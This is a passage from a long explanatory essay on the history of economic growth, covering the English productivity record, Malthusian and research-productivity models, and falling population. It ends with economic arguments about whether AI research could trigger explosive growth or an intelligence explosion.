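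Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, doubts that medieval employers paid competitive wages. Many people farmed under customary tenancies or shared common land, and he points to women's wages after the Black Death as evidence against a free labour market. Bouscasse and colleagues answer that underpayment by a constant percentage would not affect their results. If employers gradually lost the power to underpay, the change would look like productivity growth, but Bouscasse and colleagues expect the error to be small because the process was slow.

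Part of their disagreement with Clark comes from a mistake in his 2010 series, which made productivity appear to fall by about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s. Clark later corrected it. Other differences in data and method remain, but the two sides agree more closely on when growth began than on the level of medieval productivity. According to Robinson, Clark dates the start of growth to the 1630s or 1640s.

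### What an early start does to the explanations

#### Parliament and property rights

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that growth rested on the political settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Crown now had to share power with Parliament and the common-law courts. This made property secure, so people could invest without fearing that the king would take the proceeds.

If growth began around 1600, this settlement can't have started it. In the simplest version of the model, productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680. Growth also changed little afterwards, from 4.2% a decade between 1640 and 1680 to 4.5% a decade between 1680 and 1810. Secure property may still have helped sustain growth, and Bouscasse and colleagues mention research on how Parliament simplified property rights after 1688.

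Robinson replies that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 was one part of a long process of institutional change. The Tudors had reorganised the government in the 1530s, and the Statute of Monopolies followed in 1623 and the Petition of Right in 1628. One historian calculates that more people voted in the first half of the seventeenth century than in the eighteenth. This reply keeps the institutional explanation plausible but makes it harder to test, because a process lasting more than 150 years is consistent with almost any starting date for productivity growth.

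#### Trade, printing and belief in progress

The history of English trade fits well with productivity growth beginning in 1600. English merchants founded the East India Company that year, and the Virginia Company established a settlement in America in 1607. Exports of woollen cloth grew quickly, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them through the Civil War of 1642–51 and the Glorious Revolution. Marxists also believe that economic change came first and led to the political upheavals, and growth before the Civil War supports them on this point. Robinson, however, gives priority to institutions. Spain also had an American empire, but its merchants faced a different political system. In England, Parliament partly succeeded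 in blocking royal monopolies, so more merchants could enter Atlantic trade.

Printing spread across Europe after 1450. Books became much cheaper, and literacy in England rose in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities with printing presses grew faster than similar cities without them. But much of Europe had presses, so printing alone can't explain why England's economy pulled ahead.

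The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that the decisive change was cultural. People came to believe that they could improve their lives through science and reason, so they sought useful knowledge and applied it. This belief was spreading around the time productivity growth began, but it has no clear starting date, and Bouscasse and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly when Mokyr's theory implies growth should begin.

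#### Expensive workers and cheap coal

Robert Allen argues that inventors developed the spinning jenny, the steam engine and coke-fired iron smelting in eighteenth-century Britain because wages there were high and coal was cheap, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines. For example, a machine that cost £20 a year to run and replaced one worker would save money if the worker cost £25 a year, but not if the worker cost £15 or if expensive coal raised the running cost to £30.

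An early start to productivity growth supports Allen's theory, because he attributes the high wages partly to seventeenth-century growth. His theory can't explain that growth, but it can explain why the economy turned to coal and why land became less important.

Allen also explains growth around 1600, arguing that English yeomen (small farmers) gained stronger rights to their land over several centuries and so had more reason to improve it. Robinson finds farming a puzzling source of growth at that time, since the climate was unusually cold and the famous agricultural improvers, such as Jethro Tull, came later.

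The date when productivity growth began is more useful for ruling out causes than for choosing among those that remain. Trade, printing, a new culture and the rise of the yeomen all came early enough to have caused it, and we can't separate their effects using a single country's history.

### Earlier bursts that faded

Other economies had grown for a century or more before England's did. The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such periods "efflorescences". Examples include ancient Greece and Rome, the Islamic golden age, Song China from the tenth to the thirteenth century, and the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century.

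Some historians take these bursts as evidence against Malthus, because incomes should have returned quickly to subsistence. Bouscasse and colleagues show that the return can be very slow. They find that a doubling of income in England raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population needed more than a century to recover half of its loss. Steady productivity growth could therefore keep wages high for a long time. In their model, wages tend towards a level given by

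ln(wage) = μ/(θ·γ) + constant.

Here μ is productivity growth per decade, θ is now the exponent on land, and γ describes how strongly population growth responds to income. With θ = 0.49 and γ = 0.09, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles wages, and 6% quadruples them.

Suppose productivity grows by 3% a decade for 200 years and then stops. Wages are about 60% higher at the end of the burst than at the start, and still about a quarter higher a little over a century later. They eventually return to their old level, but productivity remains 80% higher and the population is more than three times as large. A burst can therefore raise technology permanently even when it seems to leave no trace in wages, and the gain would show up in Kremer's population figures.

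The Dutch case shows how hard it is to recognise when a burst of growth is fading. Clark and McComb cite estimates that Dutch output per person in the 1790s was 2.75 times its 1347 level, an average growth rate of 0.22% a year. Income was therefore still high more than a century after the golden age. But Clark and McComb find no clear upward trend in Dutch wages, and they reject the claim that the Netherlands had escaped Malthus's limits. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that China's economy declined and that its income was below England's by 1570.

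English growth between 1600 and 1760 was no faster than in this temporary burst. If productivity had stopped growing in 1760, historians might now count the period as another efflorescence. A return to stagnation became much less likely because land became less important in production. With the exponent on land at its 1860 value of 0.22, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages 19-fold, even if population kept responding to income as before. Productivity growth may therefore have begun in 1600, while England escaped the Malthusian trap later, with coal.

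### Growth outside Britain

The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* covers 169 countries, but according to the Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), its income estimates go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution for only 13 of them. The estimates show pockets of growth before 1820, but the world economy began to accelerate only after that year. Comparisons between countries also depend on which year's prices serve as the benchmark, a problem Bolt and van Zanden (2025) examine in *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*.

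Wages show much the same pattern. Clark and McComb find no clear rise before 1800 in Italy, Spain, Sweden, the Ottoman Empire or Japan. But world population had already begun to grow faster by the eighteenth century, so 1820 is a better starting date for growth in income per person than for growth in total output.

The dates for England and the world can differ this much because England had less than 1% of the world's people in 1600. As with early farming, even a sudden local change would at first have been invisible in the world total.

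### What the dates imply about the shape of growth

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, extended the income estimates of Broadberry and colleagues to 1913 and looked for changes in trend. They divided the record into periods of constant percentage growth.

| Period | Growth in income per person, per year |
|---|---|
| 1270–1663, apart from the Black Death | 0.03% |
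| 1663–1707 | 0.84% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% |

In this analysis, the Black Death raised income per person by 36% without changing the trend. Growth then sped up in the 1660s, slowed for more than a century and sped up again in the 1820s.

A long, gradual start would fit continuous acceleration best, and Kremer's slow medieval growth could have been its first stage. The slowdown after 1707 doesn't fit a steady rise, but a model with large random shocks, like Roodman's, allows for such interruptions. Total output is closer than productivity to what Roodman studied, and Crafts and Mills find that it grew by 0.60% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2.04% a year afterwards. Growth of 0.60% a year makes an economy about six times as large over three centuries, and with Roodman's scale exponent of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about 2.7-fold as a result. His equation describes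 the whole world, so England could have departed from it, but England's record adds little support for continuous acceleration.

Stagnation until about 1800 followed by rapid growth would fit a model with a single, fast escape from the Malthusian state, such as Hansen and Prescott's. If growth began in the seventeenth century, the escape took about 200 years. Crafts and Mills think that a small acceleration followed by a larger one matches Galor's theory, in which slow growth begins before the economy leaves its Malthusian state.

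The breaks are also close to Philippon's, at 1650 and 1830, which favours stepwise growth. But the sharp breaks come partly from the method. Crafts and Mills chose their dates by eye, guided by what Broadberry and colleagues had written, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. Another study of the same data, extended to 2011, puts the breaks in 1582 and 1853. When Crafts and Mills fitted a flexible curve instead of straight segments, the margins of error were so wide that growth did not differ significantly between any two periods.

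The English estimates also cannot show whether productivity rose by the same absolute amount each year between the breaks. If it did, growth would have slowed from about 2.5% a decade in 1600 to 1.6% by 1810, and both rates are well within the range that Bouscasse and colleagues give.

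## Why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century

The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, and that of world output stopped rising soon afterwards. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) puts the turning point for both at 1973. In an accelerating economy, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. The doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took 19 years, but at the present growth rate another would take about 23.

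Growth is now far slower than the old pattern would predict. Even at 3% a year, an economy becomes almost six times as large in sixty years. With Roodman's scale exponent of 0.55, that expansion should have made the growth rate more than two and a half times as high, but the rate has fallen.

Part of the fall in output growth comes from slower population growth, because total output is income per person multiplied by the number of people. Roodman calculates that US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person grew at its average rate in both decades, total output growth fell from about 4.6% to 2.4%. World population growth fell from a peak of a little over 2% a year to about 1.2% in the early 2000s. It was 0.8% in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's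 *Digital 2026* (2025). The decline from the peak takes more than a percentage point off world output growth, but it doesn't explain why growth in income per person hasn't sped up to compensate.

### Smaller families

The demographic transition is the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fell first, so populations grew faster for a few decades, and then birth rates fell too. Women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s.

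In Kremer's model, growth accelerated because more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. This loop broke when extra output stopped leading to larger populations. Scott Alexander popularized the argument in a Slate Star Codex post, *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. He plotted how long the world economy took to double at different dates. The doubling times fell in a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but they stopped falling around 1960. Alexander argues that societies used to turn extra output into extra people, some of whom became inventors, whereas modern societies turn it into machines, which can't invent things.

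Alexander's chart exaggerates how sharp the break was. It plots years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the last few decades, and a later reference year would compress them. He reports a similar pattern when he plots doubling times against the size of the economy, which avoids this distortion, but he labels the post "very speculative".

Smaller families ended the acceleration of population growth, but it would have ended a few decades later even if families had stayed large. On von Foerster's curve, the growth rate is one divided by the years left until November 2026, so population would have had to grow by 3% a year in 1993 and by 5% in 2007. Hardly any population has kept up growth of more than 3 or 4% for long, because there is a limit to how many children women can have.

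It is less clear why families became smaller. Kremer assumed that people have fewer children once their income passes a certain level, while Galor and Weil assumed that parents choose to have a few children and educate them well. Both assumptions fit the history of Europe. The recent decline looks different, according to an abstract by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They studied 236 countries since 1950 and found that most of the fall in births occurred outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They say that none of the usual explanations can account for this. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. If they are right, rising incomes were only one of the causes.

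Population alone can't explain why technology stopped accelerating. In Kremer's model, technological progress depends on the number of inventors, and that number has grown much faster than the population.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

US research effort has increased about 20-fold since the 1930s, but US productivity is growing more slowly than it did then. If technology improved in proportion to the number of inventors, as Kremer assumed, productivity would now be growing about 20 times as fast as it did in the 1930s.

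Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, conclude that each researcher now achieves much less. They measure research productivity by dividing a growth rate by the number of researchers. As the OECD explains, they divide research spending by scientists' wages to get the number of scientists the money could have hired, rather than using a headcount, so spending on laboratories and equipment counts too.

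The table shows their main cases, as summarised in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*.

| | Growth | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a computer chip, 1971–2014 | steady at 35% a year | 18-fold |
| US crop yields, 1969–2009 | about 1.5% a year | 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop |
| US productivity since the 1930s | slower than before | about 20-fold |

The first row is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued only because the industry kept adding researchers. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade.

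#### What counts as one idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the finding of falling research productivity follows from how Bloom and colleagues define ideas. Bloom and colleagues define them so that a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth, and on that definition research productivity in chips fell 18-fold. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity for the same chips rose 64,000-fold, because engineers added transistors about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as much effort.

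Guzey and colleagues also point out that Bloom and colleagues measure progress differently in different cases. For medicine, they count years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy has risen by roughly equal amounts over time. If researchers always pick the measure on which progress looks steady, research productivity has to fall whenever research effort rises. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, trace the result to the same definition and challenge it with evidence from US farming.

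The criticism is right about chips but matters much less elsewhere. Guzey and colleagues show that crop yields rose nearly linearly, so the yearly gain per hectare was about the same in 2009 as in 1969. Research effort grew at least sixfold over that period, so each researcher added less, whether gains are measured in absolute or percentage terms. The same is true of the whole economy if US total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by equal amounts each year, as Philippon argues. In these cases, measuring absolute gains makes the decline in research productivity smaller but does not reverse it.

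Percentages are the right measure for this question because acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate. Guzey and colleagues quote Bloom and colleagues as conceding that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title than "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Their finding is hard to dispute when it is stated as a claim about exponential growth.

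#### Ideas that don't reach the market

A different objection is that researchers have as many good ideas as ever, but the economy makes less use of them. Asterisk reports work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked US firms to their patents. The average firm's patents per dollar of research spending have risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data are too noisy to rule out no change. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, has tripled.

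Share prices now rise less when a firm gets a patent. Other research that Asterisk cites finds that less productive US firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones, and that firms that fall behind an industry's leader no longer catch up as they used to. Nobody knows for certain why these changes have happened.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms may now patent things they would once have kept secret or not bothered to protect. The market explanation also covers only the period since the late 1970s, but research effort had been growing without faster productivity growth since the 1930s. It could still explain part of the recent slowdown, and that part would be easier to reverse than a shortage of ideas.

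### Growth that needs ever more researchers

Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the work on research productivity, has a theory that fits both the steady growth and the rising effort. It starts from the equation for ideas, dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ. Dividing by A gives

growth rate of technology = c·R^λ/A^(1−φ).

If φ is below 1, the bottom of the fraction rises as technology improves, and growth slows down unless the number of researchers R also rises. Growth is steady only when the top and bottom grow at the same rate, which means that

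growth rate of technology = [λ/(1−φ)] × growth rate of researchers.

One set of estimates by Bloom and colleagues is λ = 1 and φ = −2, which makes the bracket one third. They also calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of 5.5% a year, to keep growth constant. A third of 5.5% is 1.8%, close to the long-run growth of US income per person. The match illustrates the theory but does not independently confirm it, because the estimates come from much the same records. In the theory, research effort kept growing at a high rate, so income growth neither sped up nor collapsed.

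The number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever, since at most everyone could become a researcher. Once the share of researchers levels off, their number grows only as fast as the population. With the population growing by 0.9% a year, income per person would grow by 0.3% a year and take more than two centuries to double.

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) examines what happens if the population shrinks. The table uses Jones's equations with λ = 1 and φ = −2, starting from 1% growth and assuming researchers are a fixed share of the population.

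| Change in population per year | Income per person after 100 years (today = 1) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | 1.8 | grows by 0.33% a year |
| 0 | 1.6 | keeps growing, ever more slowly |
| −0.5% | 1.5 | levels off at 1.9 |
| −1% | 1.4 | levels off at 1.6 |

Income has a ceiling in the last two rows because the total amount of future research is finite. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, all future research equals what today's population would do in 100 years. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears. For a 1% decline, he estimates that the ceiling is 60 to 90% above today's income, and his equations imply that it takes about 50 to 75 years to get halfway there. The 85 to 133 years he reports match a decline of 0.5% a year.

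Older theories of growth assume that φ is 1, so a constant population produces constant growth. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, these theories also imply a ceiling on income, but a higher one, at 2.7 times today's level.

Whether the population grows or shrinks makes little difference to income within a century, but it determines what happens after that. Steady growth of 1% a year would multiply income by 2.7 in a century, and every row of the table is far below that. Most of the shortfall comes from ideas getting harder to find while the share of researchers stays fixed.

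### When the population will peak

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the UN's latest projection, has the world's population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. That peak comes half a century after the one in Yakovenko's formula. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Its projection for 2100 fell by 700 million over the same decade, according to a UN press statement (United Nations, 2024).

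Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and a stable population needs about 2.1. The world's population keeps rising for decades even as births fall, because earlier growth left many young people who have yet to become parents. The UN attributes 79% of the increase up to 2054 to this momentum.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak much sooner, in about 2056, according to the Izvestia report *Мир вошел в эпоху сокращения населения из-за падения рождаемости* (Баюшкина, 2026). They think births worldwide have probably already dropped below the level that keeps the population stable. Of the trends they estimate for individual countries, 219 point downward and none is levelling off. They also argue that nothing in an economy pushes births back to 2.1 per woman. Because women have whole numbers of children, small changes in family life can have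 large effects on the average, which falls from 1.8 to 1.3 if half of all women have one child fewer.

The population might not shrink forever. Jones mentions that groups with large families could become a larger share of the population, and gives the example of ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. This would take generations, and would happen only if the children of such groups also have large families.

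### Why steady growth is the harder fact to explain

Jones's theory explains a slowdown well, but Roodman thinks economists should be more puzzled by the two centuries of nearly constant growth in income per person than by the acceleration before them. He considers population growth, which Jones had proposed, the most plausible source of constant growth. Yet US population growth fell by three quarters while income per person kept growing at about the same rate.

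Jones partly explains why growth stayed steady. Ideas cross borders, so growth depends on the number of people producing ideas anywhere, and that number kept rising as more countries and a larger share of their people took up research. But this explanation makes the steadiness something of a coincidence, because research effort had to grow at just the right pace for 200 years, through wars, depressions and the spread of mass schooling, to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

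The estimate of φ = −2 also can't hold for all of history. In a Malthusian economy in which land's share is one third, population is proportional to A³. With λ = 1, the growth rate of technology is proportional to R/A³. If inventors are a fixed share of the population, R is also proportional to A³, so growth would have been exponential from the beginning. Since it sped up, either land's share was smaller or ideas used to be easier to find. Roodman's long-run estimates show no clear trend towards ideas becoming harder to find since 10,000 BCE, although he accepts that this may have happened in the last fifty years.

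He therefore finds it "hard to completely rule out" that steady growth is a temporary departure, lasting a century or so, from the long acceleration. He also mentions the possibility that growth is on its way to becoming slower than exponential.

His own model is a weak guide here. Since 1960, world output has been lower in the model's predicted range at each successive date. If the model were right, an unbroken decline in that position, measured once per decade, would occur by chance less than once in 700 times. Something changed in the mid-twentieth century that the model doesn't include, and the model can't predict how long the change will last.

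### Korotayev's turning point

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, accepts the hyperbolic past and still expects the future to be slower. He starts with a list of milestones, from the formation of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA, that the inventor Ray Kurzweil used to argue that technology is about to speed up enormously. Korotayev measures the pace of change at each milestone as one divided by the number of years until the next. The best fit is

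pace of change = 2.054/(2029 − year),

and it accounts for 99.9% of the variation. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gives a singularity in 2027, and so does Korotayev's version of von Foerster's population formula.

The fit is less remarkable than it looks. If each milestone is half as far from 2029 as the one before, the gap to the next is half the remaining time, and the pace of change is exactly 2 divided by the remaining time. The formula is therefore little more than another way of stating that each gap between milestones is half the one before. A list could easily have this shape because its compiler knew recent history in more detail than the distant past. Korotayev himself has many complaints about how the compilers chose and dated their milestones, and he took the lists seriously only because two independent ones gave almost the same curve.

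Korotayev's stronger evidence is the population and output figures, which both left their hyperbolic paths in the early 1970s, about half a century before the predicted singularity. He concludes that a singularity in such a formula marks an inflection point, after which change gradually slows. Population now appears to be following the upper half of an S-shaped curve, which rises faster and faster at first and then levels off.

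The evidence that growth follows an S-shaped curve is strong for population but much weaker for technology, because such a curve looks the same as a long pause in acceleration until growth either speeds up again or fades.

### Whether the pause will last

Growth has stopped accelerating for long periods before. World population grew more slowly between the years 1 and 1000 than in the fourth millennium BCE, and English income growth slowed for more than a century after 1707 before it sped up again. But if the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, the length of a pause matters less than how much the economy expands during it. In Kremer's figures, world population increased by only about half over the first millennium. World output has grown at least sixfold since the 1960s, so the present pause is much stronger evidence against a link between size and growth than the first-millennium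 pause.

Growth over the next few decades might settle the matter, though better data on the distant past won't. If Roodman's exponent of 0.55 still applies, growth that starts at 3% a year should reach about 4.4% by the time output has doubled. If yearly growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points around its trend, a ten-year average is accurate to about half a point, so economists could recognise such a rise within a decade or two of it happening.

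Jones's theory instead implies that growth in income per person should decline slowly, towards about a third of its earlier rate, as growth in research effort slows. If productivity growth held up for decades after research effort stopped growing, that would be evidence against the theory. If growth recovered because productive firms won back market share, with no change in research, that would support the explanation in Asterisk.

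The most direct evidence that the loop has closed again would come from research. Since the demographic transition, a richer world has been able to hire more researchers only from a limited number of people. Alexander suggests that artificial intelligence could remove this limit by turning money into researchers again. Discoveries would then start to increase with spending even where the number of human researchers stayed the same, and research records could show this years before it was visible in world output.

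## What the earlier transitions suggest about machine intelligence

If machines can do research, an economy can add researchers without waiting for people to grow up. It can use its output to build more machine researchers, whose ideas then raise output again. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson described this in 2021 as a new loop from ideas to AI systems and back to ideas. At the time, he put the chance that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100 at more than 30%.

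History supports this argument up to a point. Growth sped up while more output led to more inventors, and stopped speeding up after families became smaller. But such a feedback loop can be too weak to make growth accelerate.

### How strong the loop has to be

Suppose the population is constant and a fixed share of output pays for machine researchers (R), who improve technology (A) according to the usual equation for producing ideas, dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^φ. A 1% improvement in technology then raises output, which pays for more researchers, and the number of researchers in turn affects how fast technology improves.

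1. Output rises by 1/(1−α) percent, where α is capital's share in production. With α = 0.3, that is 1.43%.
2. Spending on research rises by the same 1.43%.
3. Each 1% of extra research eventually improves technology by λ/(1−φ) percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses values for the whole economy that correspond to λ = 0.75 and φ = −1.4, which makes this ratio 0.31. Technology therefore improves by another 0.45%.

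The second round is less than half as large as the first, the third is smaller still, and the gains add up to less than 2%. Growth accelerates only if each round is larger than the one before, which requires

λ/(1−φ) > 1 − α.

With a ratio of 0.31, capital's share would have to be above 69%. On these numbers, machine researchers alone wouldn't make growth superexponential. Machines would also have to do most of the work on farms and in factories and offices, leaving less than a third of income for human labour. If machines did nearly all of this work, growth would accelerate even if new ideas were very hard to find.

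Growth could still be extraordinarily fast for a while without meeting this condition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a calculation in which the number of effective researchers grows fivefold every year for a decade. Total factor productivity rises about 50-fold, as much as it would in 300 years at the usual pace. The calculation takes the growth in researchers as given and assumes that nothing else holds research back.

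Software offers a shorter feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI systems that expand the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. If these systems make their own software 1% more efficient, the same chips can run 1% more of them. Software progress then accelerates without new chips if λ/(1−φ) for AI research is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such efficiency gains to population growth. Without them, the number of automated researchers is fixed, and in Jones's theory a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth.

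The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that even fully automated research slows down if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them.

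### Tasks that hold back the rest

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied economies in which machines take over both production and research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle cause a singularity, but that the sectors hardest to improve would limit growth.

A formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows how this happens in AI research itself. If a program has two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, its overall efficiency A is given by

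1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If the two parts cost the same at first and AI then makes the second a thousand times as efficient, the whole program becomes only about twice as efficient, because the first part still costs as much as before.

The same reasoning applies to an economy that needs many tasks in fixed proportions. If machines are plentiful, output depends on how much people can produce in the tasks machines can't do. When machines take over half of those tasks, people concentrate on the other half, and output doubles. It then stops growing until machines take over more. In this simple case, growth of 2% a year requires machines to take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, and growth of 30% a year requires them to take over 23%.

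Explosive growth is therefore still possible with bottlenecks, but it depends on the speed of automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* mentions a 2026 model in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. A steady pace of automation may help explain why machines have been replacing human work for two centuries without making growth explode.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers whether people might permanently keep some physical jobs. If computing power has an upper limit, people can keep some of these jobs because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people keep them only if at least one essential task is impossible to automate at any price. This condition is hard to meet, since human bodies already do this work with modest amounts of energy.

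In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against expecting explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but they also thought nobody could yet be highly confident that AI would cause such growth.

Chips could be a bottleneck too. Some improvements to AI software help mainly in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. If most progress is like this, better software soon stops helping unless the number of chips grows as well. Davidson expects the effect to be small, but his estimate depends on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish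 the data.

### A small sector that doubles every year

Imagine a sector that produces 1% of world output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2.5%. Roodman gives 2.5% or less as the growth rate that a conventional forecast for this century would lead one to expect. At first, total growth is

0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 2.5% = 3.5%,

which is within the range of an ordinary good year. If prices stay the same, the sector makes up 13% of the economy after four years, and total growth is 15%. After six years its share is 36%, and the total is growing by 37% a year. Christiano thinks that something like this could happen with AI, with an automated part of the economy doubling every year or two until it dominates the total.

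Prices are unlikely to stay the same, however. When one product becomes abundant, its price falls, and what happens to its share of spending depends on whether it can replace other things. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The ratio of spending on the fast sector to spending on everything else changes in proportion to

(relative quantity)^((σ−1)/σ).

If σ is above 1, people use the cheap product in place of others and its share rises. If σ is below 1, the product is useful mainly in combination with others, so its price falls faster than its quantity rises and its share shrinks. The table shows the growth of the whole economy in the same example.

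| Years from the start | Perfect substitutes | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 15% | 6.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 37% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

In the last column, the sector's output rises 64-fold in six years, but its share of the economy falls from 1% to 0.02%, so its growth has little effect on the economy as a whole. Farming went through a milder version of this. Harvests per worker rose greatly after 1800, but people didn't want to eat many times as much, so food became a smaller part of the economy.

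Hanson fitted both earlier transitions, and his formula for the change from farming to industry is equivalent to σ of about 1.1, just above the dividing line. With that value, the economy in the example would be growing by 3.9% after six years. The change from hunting to farming was much sharper, because the two competed directly. Whether AI resembles farming or industry in this respect depends on how much human work it can do without human help. A program that drafts contracts can replace the whole service only if no lawyer has to check them; otherwise, the lawyer's time limits how many contracts the office can handle.

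### Economies or brains as the precedent

In 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about which part of the past to learn from. Both expected machine intelligence to bring very fast change. Yudkowsky thought a single AI system might improve itself from modest to overwhelming ability in weeks or even hours. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up, with many companies and machines trading with one another.

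Hanson relied on the record of economic eras and on growth theory because economists had tested them on many cases, whereas nobody had tested a theory of self-improving minds. He also thought intelligence consists of a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so one discovery would add little to the total, and rivals would copy it before its inventor got far ahead. Farming and industry both spread well beyond the people who started them.

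Yudkowsky objected that economic history leaves out the variable that matters, which is intelligence itself. Early farmers and modern chip designers had the same kind of brain, so the record shows only how fast technology grows when minds stay the same. For evidence about growth in intelligence, he looked to evolution. Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and natural selection produced the difference in only a few million years, without any change in how selection works. The two species differ far more in what they can do than in brain size. Evolution also couldn't use better brains to design the next generation of brains, whereas an AI could work on its own successor.

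In 1996 Yudkowsky had illustrated the idea with arithmetic. Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the engineers are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. This is hyperbolic growth again, but the example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic. The result therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

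Prehistory weakens an argument based on brains alone. People with modern anatomy lived for almost 200,000 years before anyone farmed, and their numbers hardly grew. Tasmanians had the same brains as everyone else but lost skills after the sea cut them off from the mainland. What people could do depended heavily on how many others they could learn from, as Hanson's view implies. But no group of chimpanzees has ever started to accumulate technology in this way, so better brains were necessary but not enough. The long delay before farming may also be a poor guide to AI, which starts with most of what people have written down.

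The evolution of human intelligence happened once, so it can't show how much ability a further improvement would add. The history of economic growth provides more data, but it includes no case in which the researchers themselves changed. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason not to treat Hanson's growth rates as limits, but it doesn't provide a reliable alternative rate.

### AI and productivity in 2026

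AI research now offers some evidence about how strong the software loop is, and national statistics show how much of its effect has reached the wider economy.

| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, fall per year | 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | 0.156 (since February 2026) |
| US output per hour, growth per year | 1.5% (2007–2019) | 2.4% (year to the third quarter of 2026) |

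Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, tested on OpenAI's own computer code. They found that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before.

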